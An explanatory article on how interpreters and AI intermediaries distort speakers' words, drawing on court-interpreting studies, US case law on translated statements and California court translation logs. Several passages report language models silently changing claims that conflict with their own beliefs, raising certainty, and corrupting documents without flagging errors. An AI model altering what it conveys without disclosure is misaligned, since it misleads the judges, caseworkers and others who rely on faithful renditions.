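# How AI intermediaries that paraphrase or translate can distort what people said

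## What counts as distorting someone's words?

An AI intermediary is a system that takes what one person said or wrote and delivers it to someone else in a different form. Machine translation is the oldest familiar example. More recently, software based on large language models has begun to summarise meetings, draft case notes from interviews and pass users' instructions to other programs. The recipient often never sees the original and treats the new version as what the first person said.

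The principal is the person whose words the intermediary conveys, such as a witness, an asylum applicant, a member of the public commenting on a planning proposal, or a user giving orders to software. The intermediary is the human or machine that produces a new version of those words. The recipient is whoever acts on that version, such as a judge, a caseworker or another AI system. The source is what the principal said or wrote, and the rendition is the intermediary's version of it.

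The word "principal" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who divided the everyday idea of a speaker into parts. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) describes these parts, which include the animator, who produces the talk, the author, who puts the words together, and the principal, who bears social responsibility for them. In ordinary conversation, one person is all of these at once. When a witness speaks through an interpreter, these roles are split between two people, because the interpreter chooses the English words and the witness has to answer for them. If the English sounds certain, opposing counsel will cross-examine the witness about that certainty.

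AI intermediaries translate, paraphrase or summarise what people say. Translation changes the language, as when a tenant speaks Spanish into a phone and the landlord reads in English that the boiler has leaked since Monday. Paraphrasing keeps the language but changes the wording. For example, an email assistant might turn an employee's blunt refusal to work on Sunday into a courteous one. Summarising shortens what was said, as when a meeting tool reduces an hour of discussion to six lines for a manager who was away. Many products combine these, such as one that produces a one-page English summary of an interview in Dari.

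### Three layers of an utterance

Suppose a witness says, "I think the guard hit him, maybe twice, but I was behind the door." The statement's factual content is that the guard hit someone once or twice and that the witness was behind a door. Its pragmatic force is what the witness does by saying it, and how strongly. Here the witness tentatively accuses the guard and warns the listener not to rely too much on the accusation. Hedges are words like "I think" and "maybe" that limit the speaker's commitment. Manner is how the speaker says something, including hesitation, politeness and register (casual or formal).

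Philosophers of language call the first two layers content and force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* credits the study of speech acts with showing how language does more than describe reality. A rendition can convey the gist and still lose most of what the speaker was doing. In *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, Hale discusses a daughter interpreting for her Italian father. He responds to an offer with "Tell him he's an idiot!", and she tells the other man, "My father won't accept your offer." Hale grants that the refusal survives, but the insult is lost, along with the angry reply it would probably have provoked. The father notices and tells her off.

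An intermediary that tidies up a speaker's manner can change how recipients judge the speaker. In experiments that Hale reviews, mock jurors found witnesses less credible when the same testimony came with hesitations and hedges. AI condensing can affect manner unevenly. In a test on Japanese YouTube transcripts, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compression tended to remove conversational hedges more than formal ones.

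The layers overlap most in hedges. "I think" may express real doubt or be a polite habit, and an intermediary has to guess which before it can find an equivalent in another language.

### Faithfulness and truth

A paraphrase or translation is faithful if it agrees with the source, whether or not the source is true. If the witness is lying about the guard, a translation that corrects the lie is unfaithful, even if it accurately describes what happened in the corridor.

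The American libel case *Price v. Stossel* depended on this difference. In 2007 the ABC programme *20/20* showed the television preacher Frederick Price saying that he lived in a 25-room mansion and had a $6 million yacht, a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. The clip was genuine, but it came from a sermon in which Price was speaking as a hypothetical man who was rich and spiritually unfulfilled. The trial court dismissed the suit because Price really was wealthy, which it said made the clip "substantially true". The appeals court reversed the dismissal. Schroeder (2010) explained that the trial judge should have compared the broadcast with what Price said, not with what he owned.

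That ruling followed *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations that appeared nowhere in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat every altered word as a falsehood, since reporters have to tidy rambling speech. It asked whether the alteration materially changed the meaning, "including any meaning conveyed by the manner or fact of expression". It also noted that an exact quotation can distort if it appears out of context, as Price's later did. The test comes from libel law, which is concerned with damage to reputation, but it also applies well to AI intermediaries. Whether or not the words match exactly, a rendition distorts when a reasonable recipient would come away with a materially different idea of what the principal said or how the principal said it.

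A machine summary can add something true and still be unfaithful to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and a system's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was right, but the article did not mention it. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improve a summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus.

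Adding or correcting facts seems reasonable for news but not for testimony, because a judge uses the statement as evidence of what the witness knows. If the intermediary adds the right year, the judge credits the witness with a memory the witness may not have. If it silently corrects a wrong year, the judge doesn't see a mistake that might have mattered. This second case is a real concern because *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that models silently change source claims that conflict with their own beliefs.

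### Five kinds of change

*A description of various types of omissions, additions and errors of translation* (Barik, 1994) sorts interpreters' departures from what a speaker said into omissions, additions and substitutions. The interpreters were professionals, students and amateurs working from recorded passages between English and French. Two more kinds are worth naming separately for a recipient who has to judge a case. A change of strength makes the speaker sound more or less sure. A change of status or attribution alters whose claim it is, or presents a claim as fact. The table shows the statement about the guard distorted in each of these five ways.

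| Change | Rendition | What the recipient wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I think the guard hit him, maybe twice." | Nothing blocked the witness's view, so there is no need to ask about it. |
| Addition | "I think the guard hit him with a baton, maybe twice, but I was behind the door." | The guard used a weapon. If the witness later mentions no baton, the story seems to have changed. |
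| Substitution | "I think the guard pushed him, maybe twice, but I was behind the door." | The witness is describing a scuffle. |
| Change of strength | "The guard hit him twice, but I was behind the door." | The witness is sure of the blow and of the count. |
| Change of status | "The guard hit the man twice while the witness stood behind the door." | Someone has established the assault, and the door is a detail of the scene. |

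The categories overlap. An intermediary can change the strength of a claim just by leaving out "I think" and "maybe", and Barik's scheme could classify that as omission. Change of strength has a separate name because the size of an edit is a poor guide to the damage it does.

Leaving out the word "alleged" can make an accusation read as a finding. In 1961 the US Commission on Civil Rights summarised a lawsuit in which James Monroe accused Chicago police, led by the detective Frank Pape, of breaking into his family's home and beating him. *Time* magazine quoted the summary at length but left out that these were allegations, so readers could think the Commission had found Pape guilty of brutality. Pape sued and lost. Justice Stewart, writing for the Supreme Court in *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), thought the Commission's report was ambiguous enough to allow the magazine's reading, and so found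 no deliberate or reckless falsehood. He added that the ruling did not make the word "alleged" superfluous in reports that damage someone's reputation.

Leaving out the words between two remarks can also distort what someone meant. In one of the disputed passages in Masson's case, a senior colleague urges silence about Masson's dismissal because it is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that the colleague "had the wrong man". On the tape, Masson's comment comes only after the colleague adds that Masson would save face and might be back in a few years. Cutting those words makes Masson seem to scorn an appeal to honour, when he may have been scorning a deal.

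Stewart remarked that anyone who reports speech without quoting it directly and in full must make choices. An hour of speech runs to roughly 9,000 words, and a 200-word summary has room for about 2% of that, so counting what it left out shows very little. It is more useful to ask whether it left out something the recipient needed, which depends on the recipient's job. A facilities manager who wants to know which doors block the view of the corridor doesn't need the number of blows, but a disciplinary panel does need to know about the door. One test is whether the recipient would have decided differently, or asked the witness another question, if the summary had included the missing detail.

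People will disagree about what distorts someone's words. *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation* describes an exercise in which professional interpreters, students and others assessed the French interpretation of an English conference speech. Within each group, the assessors differed widely over what counted as an error or an omission. The number of faults they reported also varied markedly depending on whether they heard the speech or read it, and was not clearly related to how faithful they judged the interpretation to be overall.

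### How a language model rewords

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers. Developers set these by running the program on an enormous body of writing and adjusting the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better, so that it responds to requests such as "summarise this interview" instead of just continuing the text.

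When asked to paraphrase the statement about the guard, the model writes a new text rather than editing the original, choosing each word based on the source and what it has written so far. "The guard hit him twice" and "the guard may have hit him twice" are equally good English, so the recipient cannot tell from fluency which is faithful. The basic procedure also does not record differences, as a word processor does when it tracks changes. A user can ask the model to list what it altered, but the model generates that list too, so it can be wrong in the same ways.

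Training does not automatically fix this. Maynez and colleagues point out that most summarisation systems of the time learned by raising the probability of a human-written reference summary, word by word. If D is the document and w₁, w₂, w₃ are the words of the reference summary, training pushes up the sum

log p(w₁ | D) + log p(w₂ | w₁, D) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, D) + …

Each word contributes one term to the training loss. A system that gives too little probability to "alleged" is penalized in one term, just as it would be for "also", although "alleged" can decide a libel suit and "also" is unlikely to. Journalists had written the reference summaries as introductions to the articles and often included true facts that the articles lacked, so the systems had examples of unsupported additions to learn from. Human readers found unsupported material in more than 70% of the machine summaries.

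Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the rate should not be applied to current systems, but unmarked changes still occur. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long document-editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, by making a few severe errors without flagging them. Editing a file is different from reporting a person's words, but the errors are just as hard to notice for anyone relying on the result.

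### Relays

Messages often pass through more than one intermediary. An interpreter translates the witness, a transcription tool cleans up the English, and a model summarises the transcript for the panel. Suppose each step keeps a given qualifier, such as "maybe", with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. The qualifier then survives all three steps with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The statement about the guard has three qualifiers, counting the door. If they also survive independently of one another, all three reach the panel with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

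Real steps are seldom independent, so the figure can be too high or too low. If the same model does every step, always keeping nine kinds of qualifier and always dropping a tenth kind, all the loss happens at the first step and 90% survive however long the chain is. But a loss at one step may make the next loss more likely. When "I think he may have" becomes "he may have", less hedging is left to protect the claim. If the chance of keeping a qualifier falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7 over three steps, only about half survive.

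*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it. Errors at successive steps are therefore less likely to cancel out than if models were as likely to insert a "maybe" as to delete one. When texts were paraphrased repeatedly, the errors also didn't accumulate as simple arithmetic would predict. With scientific findings, nearly all the shift came in the first pass. With sentences from radiology reports, it kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. It would have reached 67% if each pass had an independent 20% chance of making a sentence sound more certain and no shift was ever reversed.

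Each step in a relay normally works only from the previous version, not the source. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, translate a news item from English into Thai and back 100 times. The original item was about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the lorry driver had disappeared from the text and a bus had been fined $50,000 over a falling rock. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Even a careful translation after the tenth round could not have restored the driver, because the text it worked from no longer mentioned one.

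## What has research on court interpreters found?

Court interpreters' work is easier to check than that of other human intermediaries. Courtrooms in common-law countries such as the United States and Australia are mostly open to the public, so a researcher can record both the original words and the interpretation and compare them. Hale says this access is the main reason most research on legal interpreting concerns courts rather than police interviews or lawyers' offices. The comparisons show what competent people drop or add when they interpret, and experiments based on them show how listeners then judge the speaker.

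### Powerless speech

Research on interpreted testimony builds on earlier studies of witnesses who needed no interpreter. In the summer of 1974, an American team taped more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina. Conley, O'Barr and Lind, in *The Power of Language* (1978), reported that some witnesses used many hedges, hesitations ("uh", "well"), polite forms ("sir"), intensifiers ("very", "definitely") and statements that rose at the end like questions. They called this style powerless speech because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most. Women used it more than men, and expert witnesses of both sexes mostly avoided it. A witness asked how long they stayed before an ambulance came would answer "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless style and "Twenty minutes" in the powerful style.

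To test whether the style mattered, the team had two actors, a man and a woman, each record a real witness's testimony twice, once with these features and once with most of them removed. The witness had been riding in an ambulance when it collided with a car, and the patient died soon afterwards. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers, compared with 2, 13 and none on her powerful tape. Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

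| Average rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the tenth just missed it. Some of the drop in ratings may be reasonable. The tapes gave the same facts, but a witness who says "twenty minutes" commits to a figure more firmly than one who says "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes," so a juror has some reason to rely less on the second answer. Rating the second speaker as less intelligent is harder to defend. The listeners were students who gave their ratings alone, and Conley and colleagues wanted follow-up work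 with people more like real jurors.

Because the tapes differed in every feature at once, the experiment could not show which ones caused the harm. Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifiers*, tested the features separately and found that they affected how authoritative and sociable a speaker seemed. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations on Impression Formation* (1987), which used a simulated trial, found that hedges and hesitations also affected perceptions of guilt.

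### The question the witness hears

Lawyers choose their style deliberately, especially in cross-examination, when they question the other side's witness. Their main tool is the leading question, which suggests its own answer. "You made a report" and "You made a report, did you not?" are the most coercive forms, because the lawyer has already stated the answer and the witness can only agree or object. "Did you make a report?" gives the witness more freedom in how to answer.

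Hale quotes a case in which an interpreter turned a tag question into a plain one. A defence lawyer said, "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" The interpreter asked the witness, "¿Hizo usted un reporte de este incidente?", which means "Did you make a report about this incident?" The interpreter kept the facts but turned the lawyer's challenge into a request for information. The witness could now say no without contradicting anybody. A lawyer who knows no Spanish would not notice the change. The jurors hear the challenge in English and then an answer to a milder question, so a relaxed "no" might sound defiant to them.

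That exchange comes from Susan Berk-Seligson's study of 504 leading questions, *The impact of court interpreting on the coerciveness of leading questions* (1999). Her recordings in American courts in the early 1980s began this line of research. About half of the Spanish renditions in the study were inaccurate. Interpreters left out the tag ("did you not?") or another leading part, or changed the question so that it led the witness more, or less, than the original. Overall, she reported, interpreters systematically tended to weaken the lawyer's pressure.

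Two other Spanish–English studies found problems at similar rates, though they counted different things. Rigney examined 964 questions that lawyers put to one witness through one interpreter in the O. J. Simpson trial. The interpreter's version deviated from the original in 40.4% of them, including plain mistakes, such as a wrong tense, and changes in the question's force. Hale's study covered 1,957 questions and 13 interpreters in New South Wales. The interpreters left out question tags, such as "didn't you?", 52% of the time.

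Leaving out a tag can be the faithful choice, so that 52% is not an error rate. In English, a lawyer who says "You just happened to be passing, did you?" with falling intonation is expressing sarcastic suspicion. Hale argues that any Spanish tag would turn this into a real question, and recommends opening with "Así que" ("So") instead, as several of the interpreters did. Someone who checked the interpreting by counting missing words would mark that solution as an error.

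Hale found in 17 court cases that interpreters almost always left out "well", "now" and "you see" at the start of questions. In cross-examination, these words make a question more confrontational.

The usual explanation is that interpreters were concentrating on the facts and didn't see the rest as part of the job. Some may also have wanted to save the court's time, and some English forms have no close Spanish equivalent. Berk-Seligson recorded a lawyer repeating the question "What was his destination?" The interpreter said, "I translated that, sir." The lawyer answered, "Try again," because the repetition was deliberate.

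Some evidence suggests that interpreters do better when they know what to look for. Hale asked 11 working interpreters, most of them university-trained and many of them Hale's former students, to translate questions and answers in writing. According to Angermeyer's (2005) review of Hale's 2004 book, *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, they kept more tags and opening words than the interpreters recorded in court. They still left out many of the hesitations and hedges in witnesses' answers. They also had time to think, which interpreters in a hearing do not, so the improvement can't all be due to training.

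Keeping the exact words can mislead too. In an Australian case that Hale describes, counsel asked an Aboriginal witness, "The old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" The witness answered "Yes", and gave the same answer when counsel asked again. An English speaker would probably take that to mean the old man did go, but the interpreter stepped in to explain that the witness was agreeing with the negative statement. The witness was speaking English, so the confusion didn't come from a mistranslation. When two languages have different conventions for answering negative questions, an interpreter may have to change "yes" to "no" to convey what the witness meant.

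### The answer the court hears

Hale (2002), in *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style*, concluded from evidence from Spanish–English hearings that interpreters tend to get the content of a witness's answers right but keep changing the style, sometimes to the witness's advantage and sometimes not.

The two largest studies differ on the direction of the change. Berk-Seligson analysed the testimony of 27 witnesses who spoke through six interpreters, and found that the interpreters tended to add powerless features. When a defendant said in Spanish, "It's a small house", the interpreter told the court, "Well, it's a small house." One added "well" is trivial, but words like it made up much of the difference between the tapes in the Durham experiment.

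Hale's results, from 1,379 answers in 17 cases, were more mixed. The English versions had many more hesitations and grammatical errors than the Spanish originals, probably because interpreting is hard and interpreters stumble, but far fewer repetitions, false starts, fillers and hedges. Some interpreters consistently added powerless features, others consistently removed them, and others did both without any pattern. Angermeyer notes that, on average, the interpreters' English contained no more of these features than the witnesses' Spanish did, but a witness could still be assigned an interpreter who always adds them.

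Interpreters also change the level of formality. Hale found that they tended to make witnesses' Spanish more formal in English and the court's English less formal in Spanish. A study of three sign-language interpreters in Scottish courts, most of them untrained, found the same pattern. They replaced "assume" with "think" and "incident" with "trouble" because they considered the original words too hard for the deaf witnesses, although British Sign Language has equivalents. They meant well, but the witnesses never had the chance to deal with the words the lawyer had chosen.

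An interpreter who leaves out a single word can make a witness sound evasive. In the Simpson trial, a lawyer suggested to Rosa Lopez that she had not made a reservation. Lopez answered in Spanish, "No but I am going to do it as soon as I leave here." The interpreter omitted the "No" and began with "But I will make it". Lopez had conceded the lawyer's point before giving her reason, but in English she seemed to go straight to the excuse.

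The daughter who turned "Tell him he's an idiot!" into a polite refusal made a bigger change of the same sort. Hale uses her example to distinguish the point of an utterance, its force, and its effect on the listener, which interpreters often conflate. The daughter kept the point but little of its force or effect. Hale sees the same habit in a study of Danish court interpreters, who worked out what the speaker meant and then put it in their own way, simplifying complex language and spelling out what the speaker had only implied. An interpreter who does this may believe the rendition is accurate, and it is if accuracy only means getting the gist across.

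### Rating the same witness twice

Recordings show that interpreters change testimony, but not whether the changes affect what a jury thinks. To test that, researchers use the matched-guise method, in which listeners rate versions of the same speech that differ only in the feature under study. In an early experiment, bilingual people in Montreal spoke once in English and once in French. Listeners rated the same people less favourably when they spoke French, so the language must have caused the difference, rather than the speakers' voices or personalities.

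Berk-Seligson tested how an interpreter's handling of hedges, such as "I think", affects jurors' opinion of a witness. Mock jurors heard Spanish testimony full of hedges, with an English interpretation that either kept them or left them out. Those who heard the hedged English thought significantly less of the witness, so translating the hedges faithfully did the witness more harm than omitting them.

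A second experiment did the same with politeness, and Berk-Seligson (2002), in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony*, concluded that interpreters can change jurors' impression of a witness by changing how polite the witness sounds. Here, though, keeping the feature helped witnesses, who came across as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the English included their polite forms. This fits poorly with the Durham work, which had counted "sir" and "please" among the marks of powerless speech. If some of those marks help a witness and others hurt, an interpreter who removes them all could raise or lower the ratings.

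Jurors who understood Spanish rated the witness about the same whether or not the English interpretation kept the hedges, and the reason is unclear. Berk-Seligson suggested that Spanish-speaking cultures accept hedging more readily. Hale offers a simpler explanation, that these jurors may have listened to the Spanish and ignored the interpreter. In Hale's own experiment, Spanish speakers who heard only the original testimony rated witnesses lower for powerless speech.

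That experiment, which Hale published in 2004, used all the powerless features together, on the theory that they are harmful in combination. Hale presented segments of testimony from four witnesses in four versions each. Spanish speakers rated the original. English speakers rated the interpretation given in court, a polished version without powerless features, or a version that copied the content and style of the Spanish as closely as possible.

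The polished version scored best on credibility, competence and intelligence. Three of the four court interpretations raised the witness's ratings compared with the Spanish originals, especially for credibility. The fourth, by an interpreter who added hesitations and grammatical mistakes, lowered them. The version faithful in both content and style received almost the same ratings as the Spanish.

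Hale takes this as evidence that listeners can react to an interpreted witness much as they would to the witness directly. It also means that an intermediary can misrepresent a speaker in a way the speaker would welcome. The interpreter made three witnesses seem more credible than their own words had, and the listeners had no way of knowing this.

The similar scores could partly reflect offsetting differences between the two groups of listeners, since Spanish speakers rated the Spanish and English speakers rated the English. The study also used only four witnesses, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Angermeyer criticizes the book for not testing its numerical claims for statistical significance. The finding that polishing improves ratings is better supported, because it agrees with the Durham team's results with different listeners and a different witness.

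*Interpreting accent in the courtroom* found that listeners rated a witness as more credible and honest when the interpreter had a foreign accent, although earlier research had found that a witness's own foreign accent could count against the witness. Interpreters who wait for the witness to pause also break up the testimony. In a separate experiment, Conley and colleagues had found that long, uninterrupted answers often earned a witness better ratings than short ones prompted by many questions. Law students, for instance, rated a female witness's competence at 2.40 when she told her story at length and 0.18 when it came in fragments. The researchers thought that listeners took the constant prompting as a sign that the lawyer had little faith in the witness. If jurors react the same way to breaks caused by an interpreter, even a perfect translation can make them think less of the witness.

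### Should interpreters copy how a witness speaks?

Hale argues that the ideal interpreter would perform like an actor, reproducing the witness's register, hesitations and even grammatical errors, so that the court judges the witness and not the interpreter. Angermeyer objects that jurors who think less of people with a powerless speech style are acting on a prejudice. A halting speaker is not necessarily less honest or intelligent, and an interpreter who imitates the hesitations reinforces that prejudice. Angermeyer adds that some of the "errors" in Hale's examples are ordinary features of non-standard Spanish, so an interpreter who turned them into broken English would be adding mistakes the witness did not make.

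The objection is convincing for grammar and accent, which reveal little about what a witness claims to know. It is weaker for hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". An interpreter who removes them to protect the witness from prejudice also removes the witness's indication of how far the court should rely on a statement. Hesitations fall somewhere in between, since a pause may indicate doubt, nerves or nothing at all.

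Most working interpreters agree with Hale, at least in principle. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialised Experts in Court*, asked 50 professional Mandarin–English interpreters in Australia, and 82% said they would reproduce discourse markers and features of style. The other 18% said they left some out, often because they thought them irrelevant.

In an experiment, the same interpreters each interpreted a scripted drug-trafficking trial over Zoom. The researchers randomly assigned them to work either consecutively, waiting for the speaker to pause, or simultaneously, interpreting while the speaker continued. Some had sound and video and others had sound only. Two raters made over 45,000 judgments of how well the interpreters handled features such as opening words, fillers, hedges, swearing and politeness. To get full marks for 我觉得 ("I think"), for example, an interpreter had to keep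 an equivalent hedge in English.

Consecutive interpreters did significantly better than simultaneous ones, probably because simultaneous work leaves little attention for small words. One simultaneous interpreter said that the features went by "in a split second". Berk-Seligson had also found that the mode of interpreting predicted how accurately interpreters handled leading questions. It is unclear whether video helped, because the published p-value (0.016) is below the 5% threshold for significance, but the text describes the effect as not significant.

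More experienced interpreters scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.38 for the lawyers' questions and 0.44 for the defendant's answers. Squaring those figures suggests that experience accounts for roughly 14% to 20% of the variation in rankings, so many experienced interpreters still lost these features. Neither specialised training nor certification was significantly related to the scores, but 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same certificate, so there was little basis for comparing certification levels. One of the two with a lower-level certificate admitted leaving out a lot of "likes" and "uhs" because it wasn't clear that they mattered.

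Software can easily keep up with a speaker, so part of this loss is specific to humans. But the assumption that small words don't matter may also affect software because, as explained earlier, a language model's training can penalise a missing "alleged" no more than a missing "also".

The Mandarin study is useful because most of the other evidence concerns Spanish and English, in two countries. Hale claimed that the results in Hale's book hold for any pair of languages. Angermeyer replied that the book's discussion of tags shows how much the results depend on the languages involved, and that leading questions matter more in common-law trials than elsewhere. The safer conclusion is that interpreters often change the force and manner of what people say even when they get the facts right. Researchers have to establish which features interpreters change, and in whose favour, for each language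 pair and probably for each interpreter.

### Whose words are they in law?

American judges have had to decide whether an interpreter's English counts as the speaker's own words. This usually comes up when a police officer or border agent questions a suspect through an interpreter and later tells the court what the suspect said. A witness generally can't repeat someone's out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, because that is hearsay. Federal rules make an exception for a defendant's own statement when the prosecution uses it against them. If the interpreter's English counts as the defendant's own statement, the officer may repeat it and the interpreter doesn't have to testify. Judges who accept this describe the interpreter as a "language conduit".

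The leading case is *United States v. Nazemian*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, covering the western states, decided in 1991. An undercover agent had met the defendant several times in Paris and could understand her only through an interpreter, who did not testify at the trial. The court held that judges should ask in each case whether it is fair to treat the translated statements as the speaker's. It gave four factors to consider:

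- which side supplied the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort
- the interpreter's qualifications and language skill
- whether what people did afterwards was consistent with the translation

Other appeals courts use the same list, and *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* (2014) cites decisions from the Fourth and Fifth Circuits. The rule is still in force. In July 2024 the Ninth Circuit (2024) repeated that a defendant and a translator who passes the test are "treated as identical for testimonial purposes".

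The research suggests that the four factors are better at catching some problems than others. They should expose an interpreter who lies or barely knows the language. Later events can reveal a gross mistake, as when a translation has the parties agreeing to meet on Tuesday and they all arrive on Thursday. But the interpreters whom Berk-Seligson and Hale recorded routinely changed the force of testimony, even though they were mostly competent and had no reason to mislead anyone. Later events are unlikely to reveal that an interpreter left out a suspect's "I think".

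The Ninth Circuit has tightened the rule for amateur interpreters. In 2019 a border patrol agent stopped Romeo Lucas-Hernandez near the Mexican border and asked him three questions in Spanish. The agent had taken a two-month Spanish course and admitted to not being fluent enough for a conversation. At trial, the agent testified in English that Lucas-Hernandez had admitted entering illegally. The government argued that the four factors did not apply because there had been no interpreter. In *USA v. Lucas-Hernandez*, Bolton (2024), writing for the court, disagreed and thought it "even more critical" to check the skills of someone whose Spanish nobody had tested. The court still upheld the conviction because the other evidence, including about twelve earlier deportations, was strong enough without the admission.

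In the south-eastern states, the Eleventh Circuit has rejected the idea that the interpreter and the speaker are the same person. Manoucheka Charles, a Haitian who spoke Creole and no English, landed in Miami with an altered travel document. The only dispute at her trial was whether she knew it had been altered. An officer who had questioned her through a telephone interpreter told the jury that Charles had read the document on the plane and noticed that it was "illegal because it didn't fit her profile". There was no other evidence that she knew. The interpreter never testified, so Charles's lawyer could not ask which Creole words the interpreter had translated as "illegal", or whether they could have meant something milder.

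Barkett (2013), in *United States of America v. Manoucheka Charles*, reasoned that there were two speakers, Charles, who made statements in Creole, and the interpreter, who made statements in English. The officer understood only the English statements and so could repeat only those. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, so Charles was entitled to cross-examine the interpreter. Barkett rejected the argument that a skilled and neutral interpreter is reliable enough, because the right does not depend on reliability. The four factors might show that an interpreter was good, but the interpreter would still be the speaker of the English statements. The Supreme Court had already required laboratory analysts to testify in person about their test results, and interpreting leaves far more room for judgment than a chemical test.

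Courts on the other side answer that a defendant has no right to "confront himself", according to *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements* (2014). That argument works only if the interpreter adds nothing, and the recordings show that interpreters nearly always add or remove something. Barkett's view of what interpreters do was therefore more accurate, but whether the Constitution requires the interpreter to testify is a separate question. Judge Marcus, on the same panel, thought Barkett might well be right but would have left the issue for a case whose outcome depended on it.

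The ruling did not help Charles. Her lawyer had not raised the constitutional point at trial, so the appeals court could correct the error only if existing precedent had already made it plain, and no precedent did. Even if the interpreter had testified, her lawyer would have needed the original Creole to check the translation, either from a recording or from the interpreter's memory of one telephone call among many. If a machine had translated the call, there would have been no interpreter to question, and only a recording could have settled what Charles said.

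## How does machine translation change what a speaker said?

Software that translates speech usually works in steps. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a translation program turns that text into another language, and in some products a language model then summarises the result. The translation program works from the text, without the audio, so if the recogniser gets a word wrong, even an accurate translation will carry the error over.

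Translation logs from California's courts are an unusually detailed record of how machine translation changes what people say. From about 2020 to 2026, at least 32 county courts used an app called CA Courts Translator at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres. Clerks and members of the public spoke or typed in their own languages, and the app stored each message with its translation. Legal aid groups obtained some of the logs through public records requests. They published extracts in California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter from 35 organisations to the state's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts.

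### From a fine to a fever

In January 2022, a Spanish speaker asked a clerk for a payment plan because a late traffic fine had risen to $700. The clerk offered a form for asking a judge to lower the fine. The speech recogniser misheard part of the clerk's explanation as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever," which the translation program accurately translated as "Picar al juez para bajar la fiebre." "Bajar la fiebre" is the normal Spanish phrase for bringing down a fever, so the second half reads naturally, and a Spanish speaker couldn't tell from it that the clerk was talking about money.

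The log shows another attempt eighteen seconds later, in which the recogniser transcribed "ask the judge to reduce the fine" and the Spanish was correct. The advocates leave this attempt out of their account. The clerk had probably read the English transcript and noticed the mistake. Another clerk, dealing with a divorce, repeated a phrase five times in under a minute until "Community deaths" became "Community debt".

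Speakers can catch recognition errors like these because the transcript is in their own language, but they can't catch translation errors in a language they don't read. Earlier in the conversation about the fine, the recogniser had produced slightly broken but understandable English: "I can see that you're didn't pay on time. You're late." The Spanish version means "I see that they didn't pay you on time. You're arriving late." In the translation, the person who owed money was instead owed it, and the clerk couldn't tell this from the English transcript.

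### What tends to go wrong

A speech recogniser chooses words that fit both the sound and the surrounding text, so it tends to replace names and specialist terms with more common words. One court user needed a document about a DUI (driving under the influence). Many Spanish speakers in the United States say the letters in English, and the English "I" sounds like the Spanish word "hay". The recogniser transcribed the term as "DIU hay", and DIU is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device (IUD). The clerk read the translation, "Yes, I have an IUD," asked what paperwork the person wanted, and eventually replied that the court had no case for them.

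Another user spelled "DUI" as it sounds, "diguay", and the program left it untranslated. The clerk never learned that a DUI was why this person couldn't get a licence for three months, and kept asking for the licence. The program also mistranslated a clerk's explanation of a "no contest" plea, in which a defendant accepts a conviction without admitting guilt. The Spanish version meant "there is no competition".

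Differences in grammar cause another kind of error. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject of a verb, but English usually requires one, so the program has to add a pronoun the speaker never used. Someone seeking a restraining order wrote or said "si me hace algo", meaning "if he, she or they do something to me". The program translated this as "If you do something to me," where "you" would mean the clerk. The human translation in the advocates' letter uses "she/he/they" because the Spanish sentence doesn't specify who is meant. An interpreter could have asked who the person meant. The clerk seems to have understood anyway and told the person to contact the police.

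In *Machine Translation*, a guide for American courts, Spulak (2025) warns that translation programs use stereotypes to fill in details that the original language leaves out. Hungarian and Turkish each have a single pronoun for "he" and "she", which a program may translate as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse.

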